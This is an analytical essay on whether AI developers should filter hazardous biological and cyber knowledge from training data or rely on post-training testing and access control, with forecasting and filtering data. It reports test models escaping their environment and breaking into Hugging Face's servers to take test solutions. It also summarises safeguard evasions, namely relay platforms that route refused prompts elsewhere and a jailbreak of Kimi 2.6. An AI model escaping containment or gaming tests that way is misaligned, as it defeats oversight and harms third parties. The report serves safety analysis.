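A developer can also avoid forecasting by training on an unfiltered corpus, measuring what the finished model can do, and then controlling who may use the dangerous abilities. OpenAI handled Astra's hacking ability roughly this way. After tests put the model at the Critical level, it limited the model's full cyber capabilities to a small group that, according to Fortune (2026), includes the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI plans to widen access once it has seen how the model performs with this group.

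The main arguments for deciding after testing come from people who disagree with each other about open weights. Most of them were writing about regulation or release, and neither of the two best-known statements, one from Anthropic and one from a large group of technology companies, mentions data filtering. These arguments still matter when the training corpus is frozen, because a developer that trusts testing and access control has less reason to filter the data.

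### Three positions on open weights

In July 2026, reports suggested that some US officials wanted to stop American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Amodei replied in *Our position on open-weights models*. Anthropic opposes such a ban and asks for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. Whether open models pose a greater risk, he writes, "should emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance". He calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. But he thinks open-weight models are potentially riskier than closed ones, because it is very difficult to add guardrails or monitor use, and nobody can withdraw the weights once they are released.

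The companies' letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), appeared three days earlier with 25 signatories. CBS News later counted more than 70, and the list eventually passed 200. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI joined over the first weekend, although both mostly offer closed models. Only days before, OpenAI had been warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026).

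The signatories value open weights for competition, customer control and security. They accept that developers can't control weights after releasing them, but they want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". Read literally, this sets a higher bar than Amodei's. A test before release can show that a model would help someone make a weapon, but the harm itself comes after release, when an open-weight developer can no longer act. In the same sentence they also endorse evaluation and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), so they may count a bad test result as a demonstration. EleutherAI also signed, which shows that a group can defend open weights and still recommend filtering.

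Developers of closed models have a different reason to keep hazardous knowledge in their models. They can sell or lend it to people they trust. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all run trusted access programmes that give advanced capabilities to vetted users. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, for example, lets selected organisations use its cyber models to find and fix security flaws. The Next Web describes the project as the company's alternative to handing over the weights.

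### A measurement in place of a guess

When the training corpus is fixed, the developer can only estimate *p*, the probability that the finished model crosses a hazard threshold. After testing, the developer knows much more and pays for protection only if the model proves dangerous. In terms of the forecast-based rule, people who would test first are assuming that *R*, the cost of repair, is small.

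For a closed model, they may be right. Suppose that classifiers and monitoring would solve the problem for 5% of the training run's cost, and that a filter would prevent 80% of the problem. At a *p* of 10%, filtering is worth only 0.4% of the run's cost (0.8 × 0.1 × 5%), and even if the danger were certain, it would be worth only 4%. If repair meant retraining at 60% of the run's cost, filtering would be worth 4.8% at the same *p*. These numbers are invented, and the calculation holds only if the late safeguards work and the tests find the danger.

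The tests are much better in some fields than in others. A developer can easily simulate a computer network and watch a model break into it. In biology, the equivalent would be slow and costly laboratory experiments, according to Jasper Götting of SecureBio, which evaluates models for AI companies. *Artificial intelligence*, a Financial Times article reprinted in the Irish Times, quotes him and Steph Guerra of the think tank Rand, who says "you can't test someone actually building a bioweapon". Developers therefore have to judge from indirect evidence, such as how well a model answers expert questions. This evidence is still better than a forecast because it comes from the actual model, but it leaves a good deal of guessing in biology, where people most often propose filtering.

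Testing can also be dangerous. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype. For the test, it had reduced their refusals and left out its usual classifiers. OpenAI (2026) reports that the models reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied code packages to their test environment. They then broke into Hugging Face's servers and took the test solutions from its database. A developer that plans to decide after testing must therefore be able to contain a model whose abilities it has not yet measured.

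### What the defenders at Hugging Face needed

The same break-in became the best-known example in favour of capable open models. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's staff had to work out what the intruder had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first sent the material to leading closed models, but the providers' guardrails blocked the requests because the material contained real attack commands and hostile code. CBS News names Claude Opus and Fable among the models whose safeguards stopped this reverse engineering (taking code apart to see how it works).

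The responders then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, on their own computers. They finished in hours what would usually take days, and neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials in the log left the company.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, concluded from this that attackers ignore guardrails and that open source is the fastest way to give defenders the same capabilities (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). Forlini notes that Hugging Face's business depends on open models. The company's more careful written account recommends that, before an incident, defenders choose and prepare a capable model they can run themselves, and adds that this "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

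OpenAI responded by extending trusted access. It admitted Hugging Face to its programme after the attack, and in August it offered vetted defenders a less restricted model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that leading models had been refusing many defenders' requests at high rates. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* describes an access tier with safeguards adjusted for authorised defensive work. An analyst quoted in CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* also preferred "controlled capability allocation" to removing the guardrails. Delangue, however, wants powerful models for all defenders, "not just a few selected ones". He has a point about timing, since a company under attack cannot wait for a provider to approve its application.

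The incident is good evidence that access control can fail legitimate users when they most need access. It is weak evidence against filtering text about biological weapons, because a model that had never read any virology could have analysed the same log. A filter for hacking knowledge, however, might have removed what the responders used.

Amodei also doubts that what holds for computer security holds for biology. He worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while the defence would take years even in the best case, and he cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that accelerated Covid-19 vaccines. Hugging Face, by contrast, had closed the flaw and rebuilt the affected machines within days. Amodei wants rigorous testing before release to settle such questions. Tests can show how much a model helps an attacker,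 but how fast a country can develop and distribute a vaccine depends mostly on things outside the model.

### Knowledge with two uses

The other main reason to leave the corpus unfiltered comes from biology. In the article that The Irish Times reprinted, Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates suspicious activity on Google DeepMind's models, says the information used to create a bioweapon "is also used to create an antidote or a vaccine". A filter removes that information for everyone, whereas a developer that controls access can ask who wants it and why. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks organisations to describe themselves and their planned uses before they get fuller help with life-science work.

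OpenAI also has a specialised model, GPT-Rosalind, which reasons about molecules, proteins, genes and disease better than its general models do. The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model* reports that the company pays for selected developers and government partners to use it on projects such as early warning systems, diagnostics and vaccines. EleutherAI's alternative, a filtered model connected to a restricted database, could supply the missing facts, but it might not supply the practised reasoning that a laboratory would want from a model like GPT-Rosalind.

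Access control also hinders science. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* says that the company's standard safeguards "can create high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims, and limits the programme to select institutions that have service agreements with OpenAI. Anthropic's Fable model passes most biology and chemistry requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A student or small laboratory without approval may therefore get little more from an unfiltered closed model than from a filtered one. With the unfiltered model, however, the developer can still grant access later without retraining it.

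OpenAI uses both methods, since it also filtered the training data of gpt-oss and GPT-4o. A developer could remove the most hazardous documents from its general models and keep a fuller corpus for a specialised model available only to vetted scientists.

### Safeguards that can change

Developers can retrain a classifier whenever someone finds a new way to misuse the model, whereas a filter can cover only the dangers its designers thought of before the training data was fixed. In June 2026, the US government blocked distribution of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after reports that users could get around Fable's cyber safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier and made Fable available again from July 1. The Free Press Journal reports that, according to Anthropic, the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Correcting a filter would have required the developer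 to repeat most of the training run.

Classifiers and account monitoring can also use information about who is asking, which a training-data filter cannot. Singh (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research*, describes a request for help with a grant application on making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. Anthropic's classifier blocked the request in May 2026. Such research can serve vaccine development, but the company was especially concerned because it linked the work to a military research institute, although the application described the researchers as civilians.

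Determined users can get around such controls, as the applicants in the same case did. They reached Claude through a platform that sent any prompt Claude rejected to other, more permissive models. Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the networks that relayed the requests, but the operator returned under new identities. In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks to plan work on bird flu. Classifiers kept the researcher from using Anthropic's most capable models, so the researcher continued the work on weaker ones. A filter might have made those weaker models less helpful, though a working scientist could have supplied the relevant papers in the prompt.

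Anthropic found five such biology cases between December 2025 and August 2026. The company said of the scientists involved that it could not "assert that they intended harm" (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*). The cases show that monitoring finds worrying activity, but not how much it misses.

### When the developer publishes the weights

None of these controls works on published weights. According to CBS News, the security company Mindgard spent a week getting past the safeguards of Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, and reported that the model then produced recipes for chemical weapons. Moonshot AI could fix the weakness in a later version, but unlike Anthropic with Fable, it could not make people who had already downloaded the model switch to the new one.

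Those who favor deciding after testing reply that testing comes before publication, so the developer can still keep the weights private. If it does, the model is closed, and classifiers, monitoring and vetted access can all be used. Amodei adds that new training methods may make open models safer, and mentions research on building them from separable modules.

A developer that withholds a model loses whatever it hoped to gain from publishing it, such as users or reputation. Suppose it values those gains at 50% of the cost of the run, tests have a 10% chance of revealing a danger, and a filter would prevent 40% of the problem. Filtering is then worth up to 2% of the run's cost (0.4 × 0.1 × 50%) because it may avoid the need to withhold the model. In the earlier open-weight example, a 1% chance of a danger that appears only after publication made filtering worth about another 8%. The option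 to withhold the weights doesn't reduce this larger part, because the developer has no reason to withhold a model that passed its tests.

The reply also depends on developers being willing to act on bad results. Amodei would make the tests mandatory, while the letter's signatories urge policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. Even a strict American rule would not cover many developers that publish weights, including Z.AI and Moonshot AI. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global and include China. He thinks this may be possible for biological weapons, because preventing them is in China's interest too.

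## How long the gap is and how well forecasts cover it

Whether to filter on a forecast and whether to wait for tests both depend on how long it takes a developer to get a test result it can trust after freezing the corpus. If it takes a few weeks, the previous model's results are a good guide to the next model's. If it takes most of a year, the forecast has to allow for a lot of progress.

### From the corpus freeze to the first reliable test

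Commercial developers rarely say when they froze a corpus, so outsiders have to estimate the gap from what developers publish, mainly training times, the date of the newest training text, and the dates of tests and releases.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, has collected training times for well over a hundred models, though some of its figures are estimates. It lists 95 days for OpenAI's GPT-4, 100 for Google DeepMind's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 89 for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and 90 for xAI's Grok 3. Grok 3 used about 17 times as much computation as GPT-4 but took no longer, so xAI must have used more or faster chips. The list has few models from after early 2025, so it gives little direct evidence about the newest ones.

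Epoch AI studied 38 of the largest language models released since 2020 and found that training time rose about 1.4-fold a year. Starting from Grok 3's 90 days, that rate gives about five months for a model released in October 2026. Epoch AI's own trend line reaches nearly nine months around May 2027, which implies about seven months in October 2026. Both estimates may be too high, since the four large models above all took about three months.

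Epoch AI expects training runs to stop getting longer at around nine months. Chips and training methods improve so quickly that a company planning a very long run would end up with a stronger model by starting later with better tools. The limit is uncertain, with a range of about six to 14 months.

Another way to estimate the gap is to use a model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which it has little or no information about the world. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives that model's cutoff as April 30, 2026, and Anthropic publishes cutoffs for the Claude models. The table compares four cutoffs with release dates.

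| Model | Stated cutoff | Release | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | August 2025 | February 2026 | About 6 months |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | June 2026 | 4 to 5 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | April 30, 2026 | September 3, 2026 | About 4 months |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | September 1, 2026 | 2 to 3 months |

Developers test a model before they release it, so the wait for a first measurement is shorter than it appears from the last column. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported OpenAI's first warning about Astra on August 7, 99 days after the cutoff, and OpenAI confirmed the Critical level 25 days later.

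Ninety-nine days is barely longer than Grok 3's training time, and OpenAI also had to run later training stages on Astra before it could test the model properly. Either OpenAI pretrained Astra unusually quickly, or it began before April 30 and added the newest text later. In the second case, OpenAI would have frozen the main corpus some time before the cutoff.

Fable 5.1 is an even stronger case, because if Anthropic had frozen a new pretraining corpus in June, it would have had less than three months to pretrain, refine and test the model. It seems more likely that the company added recent text to a model it had already pretrained, although this is a guess.

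The freeze can also come after the cutoff, because a developer still has to clean, filter and mix the text it has collected. Anthropic distinguishes two kinds of cutoff, the date of a model's newest training data and the date up to which its knowledge is reliable. These can differ because people keep writing about an event for months, so a corpus collected in June contains relatively little about May. Some training text has no useful date. Anthropic lists synthetic data from other models among the sources for Claude Sonnet 5.5, and a passage that a model wrote last month may contain only old facts.

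Several models can also share a training data cutoff. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives January 2026 for Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. The shared date suggests but does not prove that all three were pretrained on the same corpus. If they were, a single filtering decision applied to all of them, and the forecast behind it would have had to cover the strongest of the three, not just the first ready for testing.

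A reasonable estimate of the gap for a frontier model is four to nine months, allowing three to seven months for pretraining and one or two for the later stages and the first serious tests. Developers have disclosed some of the training times and all of the cutoffs and release dates, but the freeze dates and the length of the later stages are inferences. The gap is shorter for smaller models such as Olmo 3, which took six weeks to pretrain.

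### Ways to predict what a model will be able to do

A developer can first train several small models on the planned corpus, each with more computation than the last, and measure how well they predict text that was not in their training data. The error usually falls along a smooth curve, which the developer extends to the size of the full run. This method predicts the error well, but dangerous abilities are harder to predict from the error. Ettinger and colleagues warn that small models may score at chance level on hard tests, in which case the developer has no curve to extend.

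A developer can also start from the previous model's test results and add the improvement it expects from a larger run, better data or new training methods. These results are a much better starting point than a trial run because the older model has been through every stage of training and has real scores on tests for dangerous abilities. The estimate of the improvement is less reliable, especially if the developer plans to change how it trains the model after pretraining.

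Reinforcement learning (RL) makes both methods less reliable. Small trial runs usually stop before RL, so they do not measure what it adds. The previous model did go through RL, but perhaps with fewer or different tasks, and the same recipe can improve one model far more than another. A developer can also continue RL for months after the first release. OpenAI's September statement mentions large RL runs for future versions of Astra, so these models may keep gaining abilities long after the corpus freeze.

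Tools and computing budgets cause similar problems. A model's hacking ability depends on what software it can run and how many tokens it may use. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models up to 100 million tokens in its simulated network attacks, and found that more would probably still improve performance. Recent models gain the most from larger budgets. A forecast that assumes last year's budget may therefore be wrong.

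AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* also describes a change within a single model. AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and later received a newer checkpoint. The newer checkpoint finished one simulated attack, "The Last Ones", in six of ten attempts and another, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten. No model had finished "Cooling Tower" before.

A trend line avoids some of these difficulties. Researchers plot the results of the best finished models against time and extend the line. Each point already includes whatever RL and tools contributed, so the forecaster does not need to estimate those separately. But the forecaster has to assume that progress will continue at its past rate. An industry-wide trend also applies poorly to a developer that is catching up or has just found a better training method.

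Finally, a developer can ask a panel of experts or experienced forecasters for a forecast. They can account for things a curve leaves out, such as a planned change in training, but they may misjudge how fast models improve.

### A trend that changed while people were using it

The best-documented trend for a dangerous ability comes from AISI's cybersecurity tests. AISI estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, which it calls the model's time horizon. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 16 minutes. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest.

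In November 2025, AISI estimated that this time horizon was doubling every eight months. The UK government gave the same rate for some cyber tasks when it announced the institute's first report on AI trends. By February 2026, AISI had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, measured from the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024. Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem at length before they answer. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did far better than either trend predicted, and AISI could not tell whether they marked a lasting change or a single jump.

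A simple formula shows how much the difference matters for a decision at the corpus freeze. If an ability doubles every *d* months, then over a gap of *t* months it grows by a factor of

2^(*t* ÷ *d*)

| Gap between freeze and test | Growth if ability doubles every 8 months | Growth if it doubles every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.4 times | 1.8 times |
| 9 months | 2.2 times | 3.8 times |

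As a hypothetical example, suppose the best current model can handle one-hour tasks, and the developer has decided that it needs stronger safeguards once a model can handle three-hour tasks. With a nine-month gap, the slower trend predicts a time horizon of about 2.2 hours, which would not require a filter, while the faster trend predicts about 3.8 hours, which would. A developer that thinks the two trends are equally likely should put the chance of crossing the threshold at about 50%, far above the few percent that justifies a cheap filter under the forecast-based rule. With a four-month gap, both trends predict less than two hours.

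When AISI recalculated its February estimate with single models left out, the doubling time ranged from 4.1 to 5.0 months, which means growth of 3.5 to 4.6 times over nine months. The November estimate of 2.2 times is well outside this range, and later models also exceeded the February trend. The larger error came from a change in the pace of progress, which a check on past data cannot detect. A developer that relies on a trend should therefore allow a much wider margin than the statistical range.

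METR's results on software tasks provide some independent support for the faster rate. AISI calculates from them that time horizons on those tasks have doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024. However, the cyber tests are becoming too easy. Only six tasks take a human eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task partly because, without the limit, success rates are too high to calculate a time horizon. AISI also warns that its curve is not a prediction and doesn't show when a model will reach any particular threshold.

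In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. About seven months later, it classed Astra as Critical. That interval is within the range estimated for a single gap, so a developer that froze its training corpus just after reaching High could have had a Critical model by the time it finished testing.

Without a forecast published before the run, outsiders cannot tell whether Astra surprised OpenAI. The levels are broad categories, so the time between reaching them doesn't measure a rate of improvement.

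### How panels of forecasters have done

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament brought together 169 domain experts and superforecasters, who are people with a strong record of accurate predictions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the 38 questions that have since been settled. Four of them concerned AI test results, including a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Domain experts had given the results that occurred an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%.

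The tournament also compared forecasters' judgement with two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did not beat either rule. The median of their forecasts was much more accurate, but still not clearly better than extending the trend. Most of the questions were about subjects other than AI, such as energy and weapons, and many concerned things that change slowly. The result is therefore modest evidence in favour of trend lines, and it may not hold when the trend is speeding up.

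Forecasters made a similar error in late 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert surveyed expected the best model to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. One reader pointed out that the model had solved five of 15 problems, only two more than earlier models had solved combined. On such a small test, a few problems can make progress look much faster than it is.

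Biology matters most for filtering, and forecasters underestimated the speed of AI progress there too. In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 top forecasters when AI would match a leading team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about solving problems in virus experiments. Most expected this after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025. This error matters because the median expert believed that such a result would raise the yearly risk of a major human-caused epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5%.

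People who expect fast progress have predicted AI test scores better, though not for dangerous abilities. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030, predicted AI results for 2025. Their median forecasts were almost exactly right for a set of machine-learning problems and advanced mathematics. They expected a score of 62% on Cybench, a test drawn from hacking competitions, but the best model scored 82%. They overestimated how well AI would do on a test of fixing software bugs.

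Forecasters in the same survey gave a median probability of 30% that OpenAI would raise its risk level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high during the year, and OpenAI did raise it. This is almost exactly what a developer needs to know at the corpus freeze. One such result does not make 30% a bad forecast, since an event with that probability should happen about three times in ten. But many of the forecasters did not expect a model to give meaningful help to people without expert training, and Epoch AI concludes that they were wrong.

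In laboratory work, the forecasters were wrong in the opposite direction. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the result of a trial in which beginners attempted biology tasks, some with help from language models and some without (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecast was that 27% of the beginners with models and 12% of those without would complete the main tasks. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%. Virologists, who know the work best, were furthest off, predicting 40% and 30%. Superforecasters came closest with 16% and 8%.

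So the panels tended to underestimate how well models would do on tests and overestimate how much models would help a beginner in the lab. A hazard threshold for biological weapons usually describes help to a person, while most of the available evidence is about tests. A developer cannot correct for past underestimates by raising every forecast, because the forecasts relevant to the threshold may not have been too low.

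### When the finished model is hard to judge

The laboratory trial also shows that it can be hard to tell whether even a finished model has crossed a threshold. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

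The participants worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 sessions of four hours. They had a laboratory, a list of goals and safety training, but no instructions for the experiments. The tasks resembled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, although the virus in the trial was one that laboratories routinely use to carry genes into cells. The main measure was how many participants completed three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus.

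Four of the 77 people with models succeeded, compared with five of the 76 without. The models appeared to help with parts of the work. Of those with models, 68.8% completed the cell-growing task, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they finished about six days earlier. They also got further through nearly all the intermediate steps. But the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials, and participants in both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

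So few people finished that the trial provided little evidence on the main question. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. In a statistical analysis of all the tasks combined, done after the trial, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean models made success less likely, to 2.62 times.

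Anthropic's biology threshold depends on whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training. The trial tested something very close to this, but the range around its result includes both no help and what many people would call significant help. The trial may have overstated the danger because it left out some of the difficulty of a real attempt, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. It may also have understated the danger, because the participants were beginners with only four hours of training in using the models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

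The government's announcement of AISI's trends report is more worrying. It says AI systems help non-experts succeed at laboratory work "that would previously have been out of reach". The two claims can both be true if models help with some tasks but not with a whole sequence of them. Even so, they don't give a developer a clear answer about its own model.

The trial was also slow. It began in June 2025, and its results appeared almost eight months later, in February 2026. By then developers had released stronger models, and two of the models in the trial had become available only in its last weeks. A developer that waited for evidence of this quality would add a second gap about as long as the first.

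Cyber tests give faster and clearer results, but they also have limits. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the training data might have included some of the answers, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. It also asked experts to assess the model on a well-protected browser and operating system.

Because the evidence is often unclear, developers tend to strengthen their safeguards when they cannot rule out danger, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. Forecasts should therefore estimate the chance that tests will fail to rule out danger, as well as the chance that the danger is real. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that its next model will really help someone build a weapon, and a 60% chance that its tests will fail to rule this out. It should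 use 60% to estimate the expected cost of late safeguards, retraining or a delayed release, because it will have to pay for these whenever it cannot rule out the danger. It should use 5% to estimate the expected harm if nobody acts. A developer that uses 5% for both will underestimate how often an unfiltered model will lead to extra spending or delay, even if its forecast of the real danger is correct.

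## Whether filtering keeps dangerous knowledge out

A developer that forecasts a danger correctly gains little if its filter doesn't work. In the rule for deciding when to filter, *e* is the share of the problem that filtering prevents. Experiments show its size only roughly, because most public experiments use models far smaller than frontier models, and several test a harmless subject, such as medicine, instead of weapons.

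### How a filter decides what to remove

EleutherAI has the best-documented filtering pipeline. A fast keyword screen checks every document, and a slower, more accurate classifier checks only the documents that the screen flags.

The researchers built the keyword list from 24,453 scientific papers that an earlier project had collected on subjects close to biological weapons. They gave most of these to a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, and asked it to pick out scientific terms that rarely occur in general text. The same model then judged whether each term alone pointed to a biological risk, and the researchers dropped terms that were too common in ordinary biology papers. The final list has 6,178 terms, some of them still broad, such as "bioinformatics" and "memory B cells". The keyword screen stopped about 8.4% of the pretraining documents, some 35 million out of 410 million.

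The researchers trained the classifier on about 198,000 labelled documents. The expert-labelled examples were nearly all scientific papers, but hazardous facts can also appear in lectures, news articles and exam questions. The researchers had a model rewrite papers in those forms, and they added web pages that Llama had labelled. The classifier reads a long document in pieces and scores each piece from 0 to 1, estimating how likely it is to be hazardous. If any piece scores above a chosen threshold, the pipeline removes the whole document.

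The threshold sets how cautious the filter is. EleutherAI chose 0.0105, so the pipeline removed any document that the classifier rated at least about 1% likely to contain a hazard. This removed about 5% of the mid-training documents. A threshold of 0.5 removed about 2% of them and 0.9% of the pretraining documents. EleutherAI's strictest filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the keyword screen flagged.

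A filter can miss a hazardous document or remove a harmless one. Recall is the share of hazardous documents that the filter catches, and precision is the share of removed documents that are hazardous. On EleutherAI's test documents, the keyword screen alone had a recall of 98% and a precision of 44%. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites these figures as evidence that good labels are hard to get at scale.

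Precision was probably even lower on the real corpus, because more than a third of the test documents were hazardous, while hazardous text is rare on the web. The rarer it is, the larger the share of removed documents that are harmless. The classifier rated only 0.9% of pretraining documents as more likely than not to be hazardous. If it was right, a rough estimate is that almost nine in ten of the documents the keyword screen stopped were harmless.

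A filter with very high recall can still leave a lot of hazardous text in the corpus. If 1% of the 410 million pretraining documents are hazardous, a filter that catches 98% of them leaves about 82,000, more than three times the number of papers that EleutherAI later used to try to restore the missing knowledge. This comparison exaggerates the danger, because a model usually learns less from an ordinary web page than from a scientific paper. But a developer can measure recall only on the kinds of hazard it already has examples of, so the filter may miss more than the measurement suggests.

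Chen and colleagues at Anthropic had no labelled documents, so they asked language models to write harmful and harmless ones. They tested each classifier on these documents using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect filter. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written rules, scored 0.96, and a much smaller classifier trained on labelled examples scored 0.94. But when the researchers used the two together to filter real pretraining data, the resulting models did slightly better on weapons questions than models trained without a filter. The researchers suspect that real documents differ too much from the invented ones. A filter's good score is therefore weak evidence that the model will lack dangerous knowledge. Developers can test this directly by comparing models trained with and without the filter, but before the corpus freeze this is practical only with small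 models.

### What EleutherAI's filtered models knew

EleutherAI made this comparison with models of 6.9 billion parameters. Each run took about five days on 128 graphics processors. The researchers stopped adding training data once the unfiltered model passed 50% on a standard test of knowledge related to biological weapons, and used the rest of their budget for filtered versions. One version used the keyword screen alone on the pretraining and mid-training data. Another added the classifier after the screen, but only for the mid-training data.

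The standard test, WMDP-Bio, has 1,273 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Experts wrote them to cover subjects close to biological weapons without being dangerous themselves. The test is easy to game, since a program that always picks the longest answer gets 46% right. EleutherAI therefore removed 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone. It also ran a version in which the model rates each answer separately, so it cannot compare them. Random guessing gives 25% on both versions.

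| Test | No filter | Keyword screen throughout | Keyword screen, with classifier added in mid-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 868 questions that are hard to guess | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| 1,076 questions, each answer rated separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

The general tests cover exam questions in many subjects, everyday physical reasoning, and understanding of short passages. On the weapons-related questions, the filtered models scored at or near chance when they rated each answer separately, but well above chance in the ordinary multiple-choice format. They may have kept some of the knowledge, or they may have ruled out implausible options without it.

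The researchers compared filtering with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal signals when it processes harmful material. Before any attack, the two did about equally well, with circuit breaking slightly better on multiple-choice questions and filtering slightly better when the model rated answers separately. Circuit breaking held up better when the prompt included 16 example questions with answers, while filtering held up better against prompts that a program had optimised to draw out the knowledge.

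Filtering made the largest difference when the researchers trained the models further on the papers about hazardous subjects. After 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens, the filtered models still scored below the unfiltered one. EleutherAI describes this resistance as more than ten times that of the post-hoc safeguards it tested. Earlier post-hoc safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Further training on encyclopedia text did not restore any of the filtered models' hazardous knowledge.

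Ten thousand steps is still a small amount of training. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, which would cost roughly $70 at $2 per processor-hour. EleutherAI points out that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more, so its case for filtering depends on data being hard to get. The papers used in the attack came from a public database of biomedical research, although experts had to select them. The researchers expect genuinely dangerous material to be much harder to assemble, but they say nobody knows how the effort of assembling it relates to how much a model learns from it. Filtering would then protect less against trained biologists than against people who could not recognise the right papers.

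EleutherAI also tried to strengthen the filter by teaching the models falsehoods. It had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the hazardous papers with errors, some subtle and some obvious, and added the rewritten papers to the mid-training data. This often raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions. The researchers suspect that the false papers still taught the models enough about the field's style and concepts to guess better. If so, even inaccurate text can restore part of what a filter removes, at least on multiple-choice tests.

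The version EleutherAI published at the ICLR conference in 2026 has the same limits as the original. The models processed only text and were not trained as chat assistants. None of them could have planned an experiment, so the study shows that filtering can keep facts out of a model, but not how it affects a model that can use facts well.

### Why Anthropic and OpenAI reached different results

Anthropic's headline result, a 33% reduction in harmful knowledge, is easy to misread. Chen and colleagues measured how far a model's accuracy exceeded guessing, and compared the filtered model with the unfiltered one:

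share of ability kept = (accuracy with filter − accuracy of guessing) ÷ (accuracy without filter − accuracy of guessing)

The unfiltered model got 33.7% of the questions right, 8.7 points above guessing, and the filtered model got 30.8%, 5.8 points above. The filter therefore removed about a third of the model's above-chance accuracy, though total accuracy fell by only 2.9 points. Subtracting the score for guessing is sensible, because a model that knows nothing still gets a quarter of the questions right, but it makes the result sensitive to small errors. Chen and colleagues give a margin of 0.4 points for each accuracy, which puts the reduction at very roughly 27% to 39%.

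The same formula allows a loose comparison with EleutherAI. On the questions that are hard to guess, EleutherAI's filters removed 42% and 50% of the ability above chance. When the models rated each answer separately, the filters removed 84% in one version and all of it in the other. The two teams used different models and questions, and Anthropic's filter also covered chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, so the figures don't show which team's filtering works better. EleutherAI's results do show how much the measured effect depends on the form of the test. Anthropic did not measure how well its filter's effect survives further training and left that question for later work.

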